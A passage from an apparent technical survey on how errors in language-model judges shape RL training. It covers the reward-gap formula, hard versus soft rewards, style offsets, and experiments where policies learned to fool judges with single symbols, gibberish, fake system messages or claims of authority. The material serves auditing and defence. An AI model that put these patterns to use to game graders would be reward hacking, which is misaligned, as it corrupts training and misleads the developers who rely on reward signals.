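The table applies this to the lenient, neutral and strict judges from the audit example, which all have a d′ of 1.39. It gives the gap for a prompt the policy gets right 17% of the time and for one it gets right 76% of the time. The columns for groups of eight are exact averages over every combination of verdicts a group can produce, assuming independent responses.

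| Judge | J | 17% correct, large group | 17% correct, group of 8 | 76% correct, large group | 76% correct, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| B, neutral | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| C, strict | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

At equal discrimination, leniency does the most harm on hard prompts and strictness does the most on easy ones. On the hard prompt, A accepts 66% of the responses, and only a quarter of those are correct. Because A accepts so many, each acceptance gets an advantage of only +0.72. C accepts 11%, of which 62% are correct, and each acceptance gets +2.85. On the easy prompt, the rejections matter more. A rejects 13% of the responses, most of them incorrect, and each rejection gets an advantage of −2.54. C rejects 68%, two thirds of them correct, and each rejection gets −0.68.

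In a large group, C does slightly better than B on the hard prompt, but this lead disappears in groups of eight, a more realistic size. This is because C rejects all eight responses about 40% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. A has the same problem on the easy prompt, where it accepts all eight about 32% of the time. In groups of eight, B, the neutral judge, is best on both prompts.

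If the training code doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the large-group gap is J. A and C then both give a gap of 0.35 on every prompt, and B gives 0.51.

### The speed of learning and its end point

Rad and colleagues then turned the gap into a prediction about training. In their simplest model, the policy's behaviour on one prompt is a single number, the share π of responses that are correct, and the policy controls it through a logit z. An average training step moves z in proportion to π(1 − π) times the gap, because the update needs both correct and wrong responses to compare. Moving z by a small amount moves π by π(1 − π) times that amount. Together these give

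dπ/dt = η × (J/σ) × [π(1 − π)]²

where η is the step size. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, π rises towards 1. If J is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if J is negative, π falls towards 0. Errors that leave J positive slow learning down but do not change where it ends, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate".

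They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge. This is exact only without division by σ, because with division the speed also depends on the criterion. On the hard prompt, judges A and C both have a J of 0.35, but A's policy learns at 28% of the speed it would with a perfect judge, and C's at 42%.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using 10,239 problems and groups of eight. They took the correct verdicts from unit tests and flipped some at random to set H and F. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

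| H | F | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change in every case. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than the improvement at J = +0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because a deteriorating policy writes longer responses, and the training code gave zero reward to any that exceeded the length limit, which would lower the effective J further.

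The two settings with J = 0.3 compare an extremely strict checker with an extremely lenient one, and the strict one trained the better policy. This matches the gap formula, which gives about 0.75 for the strict checker and 0.60 for the lenient one at a base rate of 12.8% and a group size of eight. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to their result for late training, where the remaining errors shrink as 1/t² if H is exactly 1 and as 1/t otherwise. But that result favours the lenient checker, which did worse, and it describes a much later stage than these runs reached.

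The experiment supports the claim about speed better than the claim about the end point. After two passes through the data, every noisy run was still behind the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would end. In their theory, the end point does depend on J/σ once training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J/σ leaves it closer to the starting model, however long training continues.

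The rule has exceptions. The survey *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another set of experiments in the survey, which used a drift penalty and a fixed number of passes, random flips reduced accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

The more serious limitation for a language-model judge is that J describes training correctly only if every kind of wrong response has the same chance F of being accepted. Random flips guarantee this, but a judge with F = 0.60 might accept some kinds of wrong response nearly always and others nearly never, and a policy can learn to produce more of the kinds the judge accepts.

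### The reward gap under soft rewards

Consider a judge with perfect discrimination that gives every correct response to a prompt a logit of b + 1 and every wrong one a logit of b − 1. The offset b is its leniency. Its AUC is 1 for any b, but the difference between the yes-probabilities shrinks quickly as b moves away from zero:

| b | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Reward gap | Gap under hard verdicts |
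|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0 |

The yes-probability flattens near 0 and 1, so the same difference in logits produces a much smaller difference in reward there. A strict judge has the same problem, and the gap at b = −4 is also 0.04. Hard verdicts lose the distinction altogether once both logits are on the same side of zero, so the soft reward retains some information that a lenient judge's hard verdict loses.

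If the reward is the logarithm of the yes-probability, as in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, leniency and strictness no longer have the same effect. The gap is 1.00 at b = 0. It is again 0.04 for a lenient judge at b = 4, but 1.96 for a strict judge at b = −4. A logarithmic reward therefore protects against a judge that is too strict, but not against one that is too lenient.

Without division by the standard deviation, a prompt with b = 4 influences the policy less than a tenth as much as a prompt with b = 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference. In a group with four correct and four wrong responses, the standard deviation is half the reward gap, so the advantages are +1 and −1 at every b. The division would be a complete fix if the offset were the only problem.

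The trouble is that division also enlarges any other differences between the rewards. Suppose that something unrelated to correctness, such as a small length bonus added to the reward, varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a group that is half correct, division gives:

| b | Average advantage gap | Standard deviation of the unrelated part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 0.09 |
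| 2 | 1.97 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 0.70 |

At b = 4, the unrelated part is large enough to reverse the order of many pairs. Variation in the logit itself is less of a problem, because the flat part of the curve compresses it along with the gap, and division then enlarges both by a similar factor. The problem is mainly error introduced after the logit becomes a probability, including rounding. In bfloat16, for example, both rewards round to 1 at b = 8.

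Dividing by the group's standard deviation does the most harm when every response in the group is wrong, because all the variation in reward is then unrelated to correctness. Reward differences of 0.02, which would otherwise hardly move the policy, become advantages of about ±1, as large as those between correct and wrong responses in other groups.

Several papers have found that this matters in practice. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 lead to similar advantages after division as rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, although the differences in quality are much larger in the first set. In its experiment, training without division improved faster and reached a higher peak reward, but a higher reward from the same scoring system is weak evidence of better responses. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language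 Model Generations* (2025) separates each reward into true quality and noise, and shows that division amplifies the noise when it is large compared with the differences in quality. In its experiments, dropping the division helped with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference in maths, where rewards were exactly 0 or 1.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error in GRPO's estimate of the training update. For a given amount of noise, that limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. An offset of 4 in the example cuts the variance by a factor of about 130 and raises the limit by the same factor. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the effect in image generation, where reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images. The policy then over-optimised for spurious differences between them, and the paper calls the inflated scores an "illusory advantage".

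When the yes-probability is the reward and most of its values in a group are close to 1, dividing by the standard deviation is a poor substitute for moving the judge's criterion. An auditor can detect such groups by recording the standard deviation of the rewards within each group and the share of groups where it is very small.

### An early comparison of hard and soft rewards

Su and colleagues ran one of the first direct comparisons in 2025, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. Their judges saw a reference answer. They normalised the rewards across each batch and used three training algorithms related to GRPO. These are the accuracies after training with their own 7-billion-parameter judge:

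| Algorithm | Maths, hard | Maths, soft | Many subjects, hard | Many subjects, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

Soft and hard rewards performed almost equally on maths. Su and colleagues suggest that matching a mathematical answer to a reference is easy enough for the judge to be nearly certain each time, and a yes-probability near 0 or 1 is almost a hard verdict. The college-level questions in many subjects had more varied reference answers, and soft rewards helped there with two of the three algorithms. With a 72-billion-parameter judge, soft rewards helped with the same two algorithms but lowered performance by 1.5 points with REINFORCE++.

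Su and colleagues did not vary the criterion, so this comparison doesn't show how either reward performs with a lenient judge. Their results are also old, and a judge without a reference is likely to be uncertain much more often than one with a reference.

### Offsets that depend on the response

The offsets so far have been the same for every response to a prompt, so they can shrink or remove the reward gap but can't place a wrong response above a correct one. An offset that depends on the response can rank a wrong response higher. If a tidy closing summary adds 1 to the logit, GRPO rewards the summary just as it rewards correctness, because the reward depends only on the total logit.

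Among wrong responses to the same prompt, those with a summary score higher than those without one, and the same is true among correct responses. The policy can therefore gain reward by adding the summary to every response, even if correctness raises the score more. This may be much easier to learn than solving more problems.

A shared offset affects how much this is worth. Using the same judge as before, the table compares the reward for making a wrong answer correct with the reward for leaving it wrong and adding the summary:

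| b | Gain from correctness | Gain from the summary on a wrong answer | Summary as a share of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

The summary always raises the logit half as much as correctness does. But under a lenient judge, the yes-probability rises more steeply at the logits of wrong answers than at those of correct ones, so the first improvement to an answer increases the reward more than the next. With b = 2, the summary adds 0.15 to the reward for a wrong answer and only 0.03 for a correct one. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it enlarges the gains from correctness and from the summary by the same factor. A lenient criterion therefore increases the reward gain from superficial improvements to wrong answers relative to the gain from correctness, even when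 it leaves the AUC unchanged.

Once every response has a summary, the offset is the same for all of them and no longer contributes to the advantage. But the judge is now more lenient on this policy's responses, with b = 3 instead of 2, and the gain from correctness has fallen from 0.22 to 0.10. The next habit that adds to the logit therefore competes with a smaller gain from correctness than the first one did.

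Hard verdicts have an equivalent effect. If the judge accepts a particular kind of response with probability a, that kind's average advantage in a large group is (a − q)/σ. Suppose that judge A, on the prompt with 17% correct responses, always accepts one rare kind of wrong answer. Those answers get an advantage of +0.72, while correct responses, which A accepts 95% of the time, average +0.61. J is still well above zero, at 0.35, because wrong answers as a whole average −0.13. As the wrong answers that A always accepts become more common, F rises and J falls, and J may eventually become negative.

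### Training with uneven errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption of even errors. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of decimal numbers, and altered an exact checker to make chosen kinds of errors. Moderate rates of random errors delayed training but had little effect on final accuracy, in agreement with Rad and colleagues. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy learned to avoid that format and then recovered.

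Wrongly accepted answers did much more harm when the policy could learn to produce them. In one version, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training stalled at 64.3% accuracy when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with a final accuracy of 85.6% with correct rewards.

The collapse is especially hard to reconcile with the J theory because J could not become negative. This checker always accepted correct answers, so H was 1 and J was 1 − F, which is never below zero. A policy learns ways of responding that produce correct answers some of the time, but the two-class model treats it as if it could choose directly between being right and being wrong. Working through the sum earned a reward only if the answer was right, while writing something that looked like Python code, with an arbitrary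 number as its output, always earned one.

Egashira and colleagues also found that the initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker with very few false alarms at the start could still cause a complete collapse. In one comparison, the checker with the higher error rate led only to a plateau, while the one with fewer errors led to a collapse.

The way errors cluster matters even when they are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They compared flipping the results for a whole group at once with flipping those for individual responses. If every reward in a group flips, every advantage changes sign. At a flip rate of f, the average advantage is therefore

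(1 − f)A + f(−A) = (1 − 2f)A

where A is the advantage without noise. The factor 1 − 2f is also J, since H = 1 − f and F = f. Flipping individual responses gives the same H, F and J, but it scrambles the order within the group instead of keeping or reversing it as a whole.

At a flip rate of 10%, J is 0.8 whether whole groups or single responses are flipped. Qwen3-8B's best validation score was 0.891 with group flips and 0.864 with individual flips, compared with 0.900 without noise. GLM4-9B's corresponding scores were 0.900 with group flips and 0.866 with individual flips. Most individual-flip settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but H and F alone do not determine the result.

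Errors that affect a whole group in the same direction are milder still. If a judge mistakenly accepts every response to a prompt, the prompt is wasted, but the policy learns nothing false. This is the extreme case of a shared offset under hard verdicts.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with two language-model judges, which predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704, and the score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller judge was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. It may have been too lenient, poor at discriminating, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations because each judge scored only the responses of the policy it had trained, and each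 had a single run.

The paper's title is therefore more optimistic than its evidence on judges warrants. Its multi-run results cover only random flips of whole groups. At flip rates up to 20%, the average score was within one point of the clean score, though the confidence intervals allow somewhat larger losses. Plesner and colleagues say they have not established robustness to persistent biases.

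### A leaky test suite

A test suite with too few tests is a lenient judge whose errors are natural and persistent, since it accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how such errors affect training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming tasks using GRPO, with groups of eight and no drift penalty. In one version, the reward came from the original suite, which had about three tests per task. In the other, it came from a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, and the larger set of tests was used to score the policies from both versions on 292 held-out tasks.

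The leaky suite gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the policies it trained did almost as well on the held-out tasks. They scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower, which is well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

Some of the extra reward went to incorrect programs. Zhang classified all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the larger set of tests and found that 47.6% were actually wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). The rest failed because of faults in the larger tests or things such as time limits. The share classified as wrong was 69% under the first version of the classification rules, and fell as Zhang added rules to excuse programs that the larger tests had failed unfairly.

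Even so, the policy did not learn to produce more of these programs. Among accepted responses, the share that failed the larger tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share was flat for another small model and fell slightly for a third. In an 800-step follow-up, none of the 12 runs showed an increase, although the test could easily have missed a four-point rise for one of the two models.

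Rad and colleagues' theory correctly predicts that wrong answers will not take over when J is positive, but it also predicts that they will eventually die out, which did not happen in any of the three models during these runs. Zhang's more specific explanation is that correct programs and accepted errors in the same group all earn 1, so the update favors neither. Wrong programs have an advantage over correct ones only indirectly, in groups where every accepted program is wrong. Those made up 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted programs.

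One likely reason the policy did not improve at producing wrong programs in those groups is that there was no general habit to learn. On the task that produced the most genuine errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. A program that passes three weak tests for one task does not help on the next task, whereas the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' study worked on every problem.

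Before training, Zhang had also sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This measure predicted where the accepted errors would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but it did not reliably predict whether performance would suffer. In one model, the held-out tasks with leaky tests improved 1.6 points less under the leaky suite, while in another the difference went the other way.

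A judge's yes-probability offers less protection than Zhang's test suite did. The suite gave correct programs and accepted errors the same reward, so the policy could not learn to prefer the errors within a mixed group. With a soft reward, a polished wrong answer can receive a higher reward than an awkward correct one, even when a hard verdict would accept both. A language-model judge may also favor the same wording or style on many prompts, and the policy could then learn it as a general habit, which the test suite gave it no opportunity to do. Zhang's experiments also used small models and short runs, so their result is no guarantee for judge-based training.

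## Finding the wrong answers a policy will be rewarded for

Before training starts, an auditor can measure how much a habit, such as a tidy closing summary, raises the judge's score and how often the policy already produces it. Together, these measurements largely predict which wrong answers the policy will learn first.

### When a style counts for more than correctness

Suppose that the judge's evidence has a standard deviation of 1 for both correct and wrong responses, and that correct ones average d′ higher. A style adds an offset of δ standard deviations to any response written in it. If the threshold lies t above the average plain wrong response, then

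acceptance of plain correct responses = Φ(d′ − t)

acceptance of wrong responses in the style = Φ(δ − t)

Since Φ always rises with its argument, the judge accepts the styled wrong answers more often than the plain correct ones whenever δ is greater than d′. Here are the acceptance rates of the neutral judge from the audit example, with d′ = 1.39 and δ = 1.5:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.76 | 0.24 |
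| In the style | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Within each row, d′ is still 1.39, because the style moves only the criterion c, from 0 to −1.5. But a GRPO group can contain both styles, and a wrong answer in the style then gets a higher reward (0.79) than a plain correct one (0.76). If 17% of the responses to a prompt are correct, and a tenth of both the correct and the wrong responses use the style, the styled wrong answers get an average advantage of +0.84 in a large group and the plain correct ones get +0.78.

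A stricter threshold does not help. The strict judge from the same example accepts more of the styled wrong answers (44%) than of the plain correct ones (40%).

The pooled d′ falls further when wrong responses use the style more often than correct ones. It is 1.09 when half of each use it, 0.38 when 80% of the wrong responses and 20% of the correct ones do, and −0.11 when all of the wrong responses and none of the correct ones do. An auditor who saw only the 0.38 might replace the judge with a larger one, even though removing the style from responses before judging them would restore d′ to 1.39.

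A given offset is more dangerous where the judge discriminates poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 had a d′ of 2.57 on all of Sun and colleagues' agent runs but 1.03 on the hard ones, so an offset of 1.5 would outweigh correctness only on the hard runs. If the scores of correct and wrong responses have unequal spread, the offset needed to outweigh correctness also depends on the threshold. An offset below d′ still earns a wrong answer more reward than it would get without the offset, as the closing summary did in the earlier example.

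### Adding a feature to correct and wrong responses

To measure δ, the auditor takes labelled responses, adds the feature to a copy of each, and runs the judge on both versions. The changes in the two rates give

Δd′ = Δz(H) − Δz(F)

Δc = −½[Δz(H) + Δz(F)]

If z(H) and z(F) rise by the same amount, the feature only shifts the criterion, and that amount is δ. If z(F) rises more, the feature also reduces the judge's discrimination. In the table above, the style raises both rates by 1.5 standard deviations, but acceptance rises by 23 percentage points for correct responses and 55 for wrong ones, so comparing percentage points would wrongly suggest a loss of discrimination.

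Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran a test of this kind on programs that people had submitted to a coding contest. For each of five programming languages they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one wrong program. They then made changes that left the programs' behaviour alone, and asked judges for a verdict without a reference solution. One change added a comment declaring the code correct, another replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and a third added comments that misdescribed what the code was for. These are the changes in z units, converted from the published accuracies and averaged over four of the languages:

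| Change | Judge | Δz(H) | Δz(F) | Δd′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares itself correct | GPT-4o | +0.36 | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.35 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.53 | +0.50 | +0.03 |
| Random variable names | GPT-4o | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.15 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.17 | +0.34 | −0.16 |
| Misleading comments | GPT-4o | −0.80 | −0.49 | −0.31 |
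| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.45 | −0.26 | −0.19 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.44 | −0.23 | −0.22 |

The comment declaring the code correct almost entirely shifted the criterion, although GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose by 11.5 percentage points for wrong programs and only 6.5 for correct ones. Random variable names mostly helped wrong programs, perhaps because meaningful names make mistakes easier to notice. With 800 programs of each kind, the standard error of a change in d′ is at most about 0.1, so the drops in d′ from renaming are only suggestive. The misleading comments reduced discrimination the most, but they also lowered acceptance, so a policy would not be rewarded for them.

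These offsets are all well below the judges' d′, which was about 1.4 for GPT-4o and 1.2 for Claude. GPT-4o accepted 51% of the wrong programs that included a claim to be correct, compared with 86% of the unaltered correct programs. But a policy can combine habits, and three offsets of 0.5 would exceed a d′ of 1.2 if they added up. All the judges were 2024 models, so current judges need to be tested separately.

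Some published measures of bias cannot separate the two effects. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong when the feature is present. For the neutral judge above, with equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, that share would be 36%, even though the judge's discrimination within each style is intact.

If the judge returns a probability, the auditor can instead compare the average change in the verdict logit for correct responses with the average change for wrong ones. This also works when the judge accepts nearly everything.

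The test measures only how a style affects the judge, but a style may also change how often the policy is right. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, policies rewarded for the word "Certainly" mostly kept their correct working, while those rewarded for "python" did not. Inserting either word into finished answers would have had similar effects on the checker, so the test would not have predicted the collapse that followed from rewarding "python". The auditor should therefore also measure the policy's accuracy when the policy itself writes in the style.

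### Answers that have no correct version

Some wrong responses that the judge accepts contain no answer. They may be a single symbol, random characters or an opening phrase with no solution after it. No correct response can have this form, so there is no hit rate to compare with, and neither δ nor d′ can be calculated. The auditor can measure only how often the judge accepts these responses.

Wrong answers that the judge rewards matter because policies do find them. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which training on maths problems against a yes/no judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the wrong answers the judge accepted were empty outputs.

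Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe an early case in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with known answers. A program compared each response with the known answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge rechecked the responses the program rejected. They then fine-tuned the judge for this task. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised the judge's hit rate from 0.49 to 0.62 and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 0.68 to 0.73. About 17% of the test responses were correct, so d′ rose from roughly 1.7 to 2.0 while the false-alarm rate stayed near 5%.

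The fine-tuned judge was better than the original on every measure in an ordinary audit. But after about 450 training iterations, its reward rose sharply and diverged from an independent score, which came from GPT-4o marking the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The GPT-4o score fell steeply towards the end of training. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of gibberish. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for training with the original judge and 55.0% with the program alone.

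Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of the symbol-only answers. The original judge accepted 23.6%, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this weakness. The researchers suggested that their policy was too weak to find it. A third judge, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted almost none of the 13 kinds, and its training reward stayed within 0.004 of the independent check.

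xVerify gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning, as a yes-probability judge does. That alone is not a protection. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a training run collapse with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, when the policy's responses shrank to opening phrases of fewer than 30 tokens. They then tested ten content-free answers on five benchmarks. Asked for a direct verdict, and with the reference answer in front of it, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them on average. GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%.

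Using a larger judge did not reliably help. Among Qwen2.5 judges from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, those with 7 or 14 billion were the hardest to fool. Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority of five votes did not reliably help either. On grade-school maths, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance of content-free answers from 12.8% to 87.6%.

### Exposure

These tests show what a judge would accept if the policy wrote it. They do not include how often the policy does write it, which could explain why Huang and colleagues' original judge failed the tests without the policy exploiting it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two into one number per pattern:

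exposure = N × p × F

A pattern's exposure, N × p × F, is the expected number of rewarded responses that show the pattern in the first training step. N is the number of responses in a step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern (its propensity), and F is the judge's false-alarm rate on that pattern. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2.1% of them and that the judge wrongly accepts 61% of the time has an exposure of 3.3.

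Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems with integer answers. They tracked 14 families of pattern, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The families include symbols, gibberish, claims of authority, fake system messages, instructions to the grader and bare assertions that the answer is correct. Each of the seven judges had the reference answer in its prompt and gave a hard verdict. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, for six of the judges on the policy's ordinary answers, and it ranged from 0.93 to 0.99.

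The policy almost never produced these patterns by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses contained one, which puts every exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore raised the propensities on purpose. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers and replaced some of them with the patterns. They divided the 14 families at random into three groups and rotated the doses in a Latin square, so that every family got every dose once:

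| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Seed 1 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Seed 2 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The percentages are shares of the fine-tuning examples per family. A judge's F for a given pattern is the same in every row, so the rotation separates the effect of propensity from the judge's effect.

Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two sets of problems and three seeds. Another 9 used the harder problems and three more judges, which the researchers kept out of the main statistical test. The other 3 were control runs with no patterns in the fine-tuning data. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 held-out problems twice. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once its accepted errors had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

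The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-alarm rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-alarm rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it had the highest exposure without being highest on either factor.

Exposure also best predicts whether a policy will exploit a given pattern at all, though by a smaller margin. Across all pattern-run pairs in the 24 core runs, its AUC was 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-alarm rate alone and 0.847 for propensity alone. The judges' balanced accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.379 when lower accuracy was treated as a sign of higher risk. Four judges are too few to show that accurate judges are riskier, but the result does show that a high score on ordinary answers is no reassurance.

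The experiment also suggests a better explanation for Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both of the earlier judges. On the harder problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge with all three seeds and the original judge with one. For the one symbol that Lyu and colleagues used, which Huang and colleagues' policy had also found, the fine-tuned judge output yes on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. This gap was not visible in the averages for symbol-only answers. Within a family, a string's false-alarm rate could differ from the family's average by up to 67 points. GRPO reinforces the strings that the policy writes, so those are the ones to test.

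Newer judges can have a narrower form of the same flaw. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single symbol on 84.7% of problems, but none of the other 13 strings on more than 3.2%. Another new model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted no string on more than 1.5%.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. There was none on easy problems, which the untrained policy solved five to seven times, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. Of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in their problems, 7 had exploitation in the hard run only, and the other 5 had none in either run.

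The judges accepted 14.7% of the pattern responses on both the hard and easy problems, so they were no easier to fool on the hard ones. But the reward affected training differently on the two sets, because at the start the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of all responses on hard prompts and 64% on easy ones. An accepted response is rarer in a hard group, so GRPO gives it about 2.6 times the advantage it would get in an easy group.

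The average effect of a pattern differs even more. As in the earlier analysis of hard verdicts, a pattern's average advantage is (F − q)/√[q(1 − q)], where q is the share of all responses that the judge accepts. For a pattern with F = 0.60, that is +0.96 on the hard prompts, where GRPO would reinforce it, and −0.08 on the easy ones, where GRPO would slightly suppress it. Lyu and colleagues multiply this average by the propensity to get what they call the expected-advantage score. It ranked all 12 first-exploited patterns first, as exposure did, and raised the AUC to 0.993. They report it as a secondary analysis, outside their five main tests.

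The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources. The gap in acceptance persisted within a single source, but the researchers did not repeat the training on one source alone.

### Blocking one pattern, and setting two against each other

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues rejected one pattern by rule, as a developer might after finding a loophole, and recorded their predictions before training. They chose cases where exposure and the false-alarm rate predicted different patterns. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in three of the four runs, and the false-alarm rate did so in none.

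In two of these runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-alarm rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy switched to another pattern. The failed prediction was for fake system messages. The judge accepted these 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage and did not spread.

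In the main runs, the patterns had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is a lot. Six more runs used only two patterns each, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. The researchers chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure was weaker on one of the two factors. Each pair had two runs, and these are the figures for the first:

| Pattern | Propensity | False-alarm rate | Exposure | First exploited |
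|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 0.61 | 3.33 | yes, step 60 |
| Unsupported explanation | 0.6% | 0.90 | 1.35 | |
| Single symbol | 2.5% | 0.69 | 4.33 | yes, step 40 |
| Opening phrase | 0.7% | 0.86 | 1.46 | |
| Unsupported explanation | 1.4% | 0.90 | 3.23 | yes, step 60 |
| Fake system message | 1.9% | 0.30 | 1.43 | |

The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first in all six runs. This is the study's most convincing result, because the researchers fixed each prediction beforehand and predictions based on either factor alone would have been wrong in some runs.

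The first pattern did not always last. In three of the four runs where the other pattern had the higher false-alarm rate, that pattern took over between 10 and 130 steps after the first. The advantage formula explains why. At the start, when q is about 0.21, the opening phrase in the table gains more per response than the single symbol (1.60 against 1.18), but the policy writes it only a quarter as often. Once the symbol fills most of each group, q approaches 0.69 and the symbol's advantage drops to zero, while the opening phrase still has +0.37. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can then spread if the policy still produces it. In the fourth run, the other pattern had disappeared from the outputs, so the first pattern, a claim of authority, stayed.

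Exposure before training predicts which pattern a policy exploits first, but not which one dominates at the end. The three patterns that came to dominate had initial exposures of 0.89 to 1.46, whereas policies in the main runs had exploited no pattern with an initial exposure below 1.92.

### How far the timing and the result carry over

In the main runs, exploitation began at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure. It would therefore begin at about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and about step 70 for an exposure of 4. In the two-pattern runs, it began earlier, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, but still within the 90% intervals. The constant 280 is specific to one batch size, learning rate and policy.

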